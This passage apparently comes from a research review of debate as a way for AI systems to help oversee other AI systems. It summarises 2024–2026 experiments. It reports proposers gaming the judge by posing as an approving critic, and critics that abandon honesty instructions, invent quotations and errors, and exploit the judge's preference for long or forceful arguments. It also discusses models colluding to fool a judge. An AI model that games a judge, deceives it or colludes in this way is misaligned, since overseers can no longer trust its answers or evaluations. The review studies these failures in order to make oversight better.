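The main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, published in August 2026, tested whether an opponent could prevent this. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved a competition maths problem as the proposer, then wrote a short critique of the solution as the critic. A smaller frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The proposer earned *r*, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earned 1 − *r*.

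The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that rewarded the proposer for answering correctly.

On problems kept out of training, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% with the true answers as the reward. Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the gap:

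(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The percentage is rough, because it divides one small difference by another and the highest figure comes from a single training run.

The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and may train for too long. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and remained near its peak.

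Some of this stability may simply come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of the training examples taught the model to solve problems, while the rest taught it to criticise solutions. The proposer therefore had less opportunity to learn tricks. But slower training alone would probably have delayed the peak without raising it.

Proposers without a critic also began to add comments to their solutions in which they posed as the judge or as an approving critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions had such comments. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and a colleague knows only that letter 8 of 9 was typed before lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first and answered 128. It added remarks such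 as "Bob can't find flaws", although that version had no critic called Bob. The judge agreed, but the correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might already have been typed or might arrive at any point in the afternoon.

The judge's explanations also shrank during training, from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the proposer did not develop the impersonation trick, and the judge kept checking solutions step by step.

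When the judge saw a second solution for comparison but no criticism, proposers learned to exploit that arrangement even faster than the ordinary one. Requiring short numbered steps also made things worse, although it should have made solutions easier to check.

### An earlier sign that rivalry changes what models learn

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found a difference between training with and without an opponent. They trained a small Llama 3 model to argue, in either debate or consultancy, about stories that the judge couldn't read.

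Judges became four percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved, but their accuracy did not rise as the consultants improved. Judges were right an average of 77% of the time over training with debate, and 68% with a single consultant.

The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had at first. The consultants seemed to quote less, and nearly all the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from their first. When a different model judged the arguments, its judgments of which debaters were most persuasive largely matched the original judge's, but its judgments of the consultants matched much less, apparently because the consultants had learned what worked on one particular judge.

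However, there was little sign that refuting the opponent mattered. Judges were right 75% of the time with double consultancy, where neither adviser sees the other's arguments, and one-round debates were as accurate as two-round debates. Perhaps a debater quotes more evidence just because an unsupported claim looks bad next to a well-supported one. Since the story was hidden, these results are weaker evidence about whether a judge can follow difficult reasoning.

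### Honest brokers that stopped being honest

In most of Kenton's debate runs, the critic started with instructions that described it as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. It was supposed to confirm correct solutions, and misleading the judge counted as a failure. In another version, the critic was told to give the strongest possible evidence against the solution and never to suggest that it was correct.

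After training, Kenton and colleagues could see no difference between the adversarial and cooperative formats. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Some of their objections identified real gaps in the reasoning, while others were quibbles, such as whether a problem was about real or complex numbers.

This happens because the critic's reward is its share of the votes. Suppose the solution is right. If the critic confirms it and all eight votes go to the proposer, the critic gets 0. If the critic raises a quibble that wins one vote, it gets 0.125. Over many problems, training makes such quibbles more common, regardless of any instructions to be honest.

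Only one run used the attacking instruction, and the comparison depends on a partly automated reading of the transcripts. Still, the result is a serious warning about collaborative debate, which has so far relied on instructing debaters to concede and seek the truth. Those debaters would probably stop conceding too if developers rewarded them for winning verdicts.

Training can also override bad instructions. In another experiment, the researchers told proposers to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. Early in training, one revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later, the proposers ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly, with peak accuracy close to that of the others.

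Critics instructed to mislead kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them. The researchers had weakened this judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Proposers learned to avoid dishonesty because it lost them votes, but critics won votes with it.

### When the critic exploits the judge

An opponent can stop the proposer from exploiting the judge and then start exploiting the judge itself. In Kenton's preliminary runs without a word limit, the critics wrote longer and longer critiques. The judge favoured long arguments, so the critics soon won on almost every problem and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

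Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, although the critic could still reason privately at any length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the debaters. A drawback of the word limits is that a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

The critic has an advantage because it writes after seeing the solution, whereas the proposer has to prepare for any possible attack. Kenton and colleagues partly welcome this, because it forces the proposer to write a very convincing solution. They compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues a client's case whether or not the client is guilty. But in practice their critics also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge had to find a "catastrophic" flaw.

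Weakening the judge made the critics behave worse. They routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. A quotation-checking program like those used in the hidden-story experiments could catch some of this. Kenton and colleagues instead tested whether letting the proposer reply helped.

With the weakened judge, both the judge's reliability and the proposer's accuracy held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. Adding the rebuttal raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and a critique alone. The rebuttal gave no benefit with the normal judge, and proposers used their rebuttals to shout and make accusations of their own.

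Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar 2026 experiment in which another team trained Qwen3-30B on easier competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B as the judge. The proposer's accuracy improved more with a critic than without one. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because critics had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. In longer debates, some critics first agreed that a solution was correct and then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

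A proposer can improve even while its judge gets worse. For example, if the critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, the judge is mistaken about most right answers. But a right answer still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still favours being right. The proposer would stop learning only if the critic got the judge to reject right and wrong answers at the same rate.

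This second experiment is only suggestive, because the published comparison used a single random seed and the team had spent more effort on the debate instructions than on those for the version without a critic. When Qwen3-30B was also the judge, adding a critic made no clear difference. Kenton and colleagues point out that this model had almost mastered its problems before training, so the other team limited how much it could write. Kenton and colleagues' model had more room to improve, which may be why the two experiments differ.

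### Does the critic need training?

If critics learn to bluster, a developer might prefer to train only the proposer and use a fixed critic. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this option in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), without training any models. It generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every combination. Picking the highest-scoring of several solutions imitates a proposer that has learned to please the judge, and picking the most damaging of several critiques imitates a trained critic.

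For example (these scores are invented), a judge might rate one program 0.9 and another 0.7 before reading any critique. If the first drops to 0.3 after a critique and the second only to 0.6, the method selects the second program instead of the first, and training would encourage that one.

The experiment used 28 programming questions, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Without a critic, selecting the judge's favourite answer lowered accuracy on programming but raised it by about 20 points on the puzzles. Adding an ordinary critic prevented the loss on programming. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy on any task.

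A stronger critic did help on some questions, when it could find an input that made the program give a wrong answer. One program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point. In a simple case, the walker starts in the middle of three points in a row. One step takes it to an end. Each attempt to reach the other end then takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average, so the correct answer is five, but the formula gave six. The weaker critic also calculated six and accepted this case. The stronger critic claimed that the answer was four, which is also wrong, but it correctly concluded that the formula had failed. It convinced the judge completely, and the judge missed its mistake.

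In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques greatly improved accuracy, while picking the harshest critique usually added little. Averaging could give a developer some of the benefit of more criticism without rewarding critics for being persuasive.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about fixed critics. In their preliminary experiments, training against a frozen critic worked no better than training without one, so they consider it essential to train both roles. The results may differ because a proposer in real training has thousands of steps to discover what a fixed critic overlooks. Arcadia's method only chooses among answers that a model already gives, so the model can't learn a trick that works on every question. Arcadia's estimates were also too uncertain to rule out a benefit from stronger critics. It is still unclear how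 much training the critic needs.

### What would a cooperative reward need?

Since the reward can override an instruction to cooperate, developers who want cooperative critics need to reward cooperation, but it is hard to decide when a critic has helped.

With an answer key, a developer can reward the critic whenever the judge reaches the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a frozen proposer, but the critic learned only slowly to support right answers and refute wrong ones. It could tell the two apart, since it learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for that alone. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too erratic to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

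*MADA-RL* (2026) also uses an answer key but bypasses the judge. Several models first answer a question, and a critic then gives its own answer. The main part of the critic's training signal is twice the difference between its correctness and the average correctness of the first answers. If 40% of those were right, a critic that is right gets 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2, and one that is wrong gets 2 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.8. The critic therefore gains most by correcting mistakes that the other models share.

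But supervisors mainly need help with tasks that have no answer key. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a reward that doesn't require one. A model revises its answer after reading a critique, and a judge compares the two versions without seeing the critique. The critic earns 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if the two are about equal and 0 if it is worse. This gives the critic no incentive to attack a good answer. However, if the judge prefers confident writing, the critic can earn just as much by advising the model to sound more confident. The paper also describes a reward based on whether a judge who reads the critique thinks it addressed a real weakness, but that judge can be wrong too.

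Rewarding both participants whenever the judge accepts their answer would be even riskier. If the judge were as passive as the one in the disagreement-resolution experiments, two advisers could earn almost the maximum reward by agreeing on any answer. The instructions in Elasky's collaborative reviews described a similar incentive. The critics still objected to many wrong answers, but nobody had trained them on that reward.

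Developers could instead train cooperative critics on questions with known answers and then use them on other questions. It is an open question whether the critics' honesty would carry over. It would be unwise to train them further on a judge's verdicts.

### Shared mistakes and bad faith

Each reward also affects what happens when both participants make the same mistake, or when both want the judge to accept a false answer. The following outcomes are what the rewards would lead one to expect. Researchers have not tested most of them in training:

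| Format and reward | Both make the same mistake | Both want a false answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy with two separate advisers, each rewarded for persuading the judge | Neither points it out | Neither has to reveal the flaw |
| Debate, rewarded for winning | The critic attacks something else, and the mistake may survive | The critic can earn more by exposing the flaw |
| Collaborative debate, rewarded for the judge's acceptance | They agree, and the judge probably accepts | Both gain by agreeing |
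| Consensus-seeking discussion, rewarded for agreement | Agreement reinforces the mistake | Any answer they agree on earns the full reward |

Debate offers no special protection against mistakes that the models share. Kenton's proposer and critic were the same model, and the judge came from the same family, so all three may have had some of the same blind spots. If the critic misses an error and the judge accepts the answer, training makes that error more likely. Critics from a different model family, or judges able to run tests or look things up, might catch more errors.

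Debate has a clearer advantage against bad faith. Suppose the proposer gives a wrong answer and the critic knows it. The critic earns 0 if it stays silent and all eight votes go to the proposer, but 0.75 if it exposes the flaw and wins six votes. When one model plays both roles, its combined reward is always 1, so it gains nothing overall by exposing its own error. Training still discourages collusion because it compares the critic's attempts with one another and reinforces those that win more votes.

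This works only if the critic sometimes tries to expose the flaw. Kenton and colleagues warn that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge, and that debate gives an accurate signal only when both sides try as hard as they can to win. They therefore want to start debate training before models are inclined to collude. Their experiments with deceptive instructions are a mild test of this plan, because a model can learn to ignore a sentence in its prompt more easily than a goal it acquired in earlier training.
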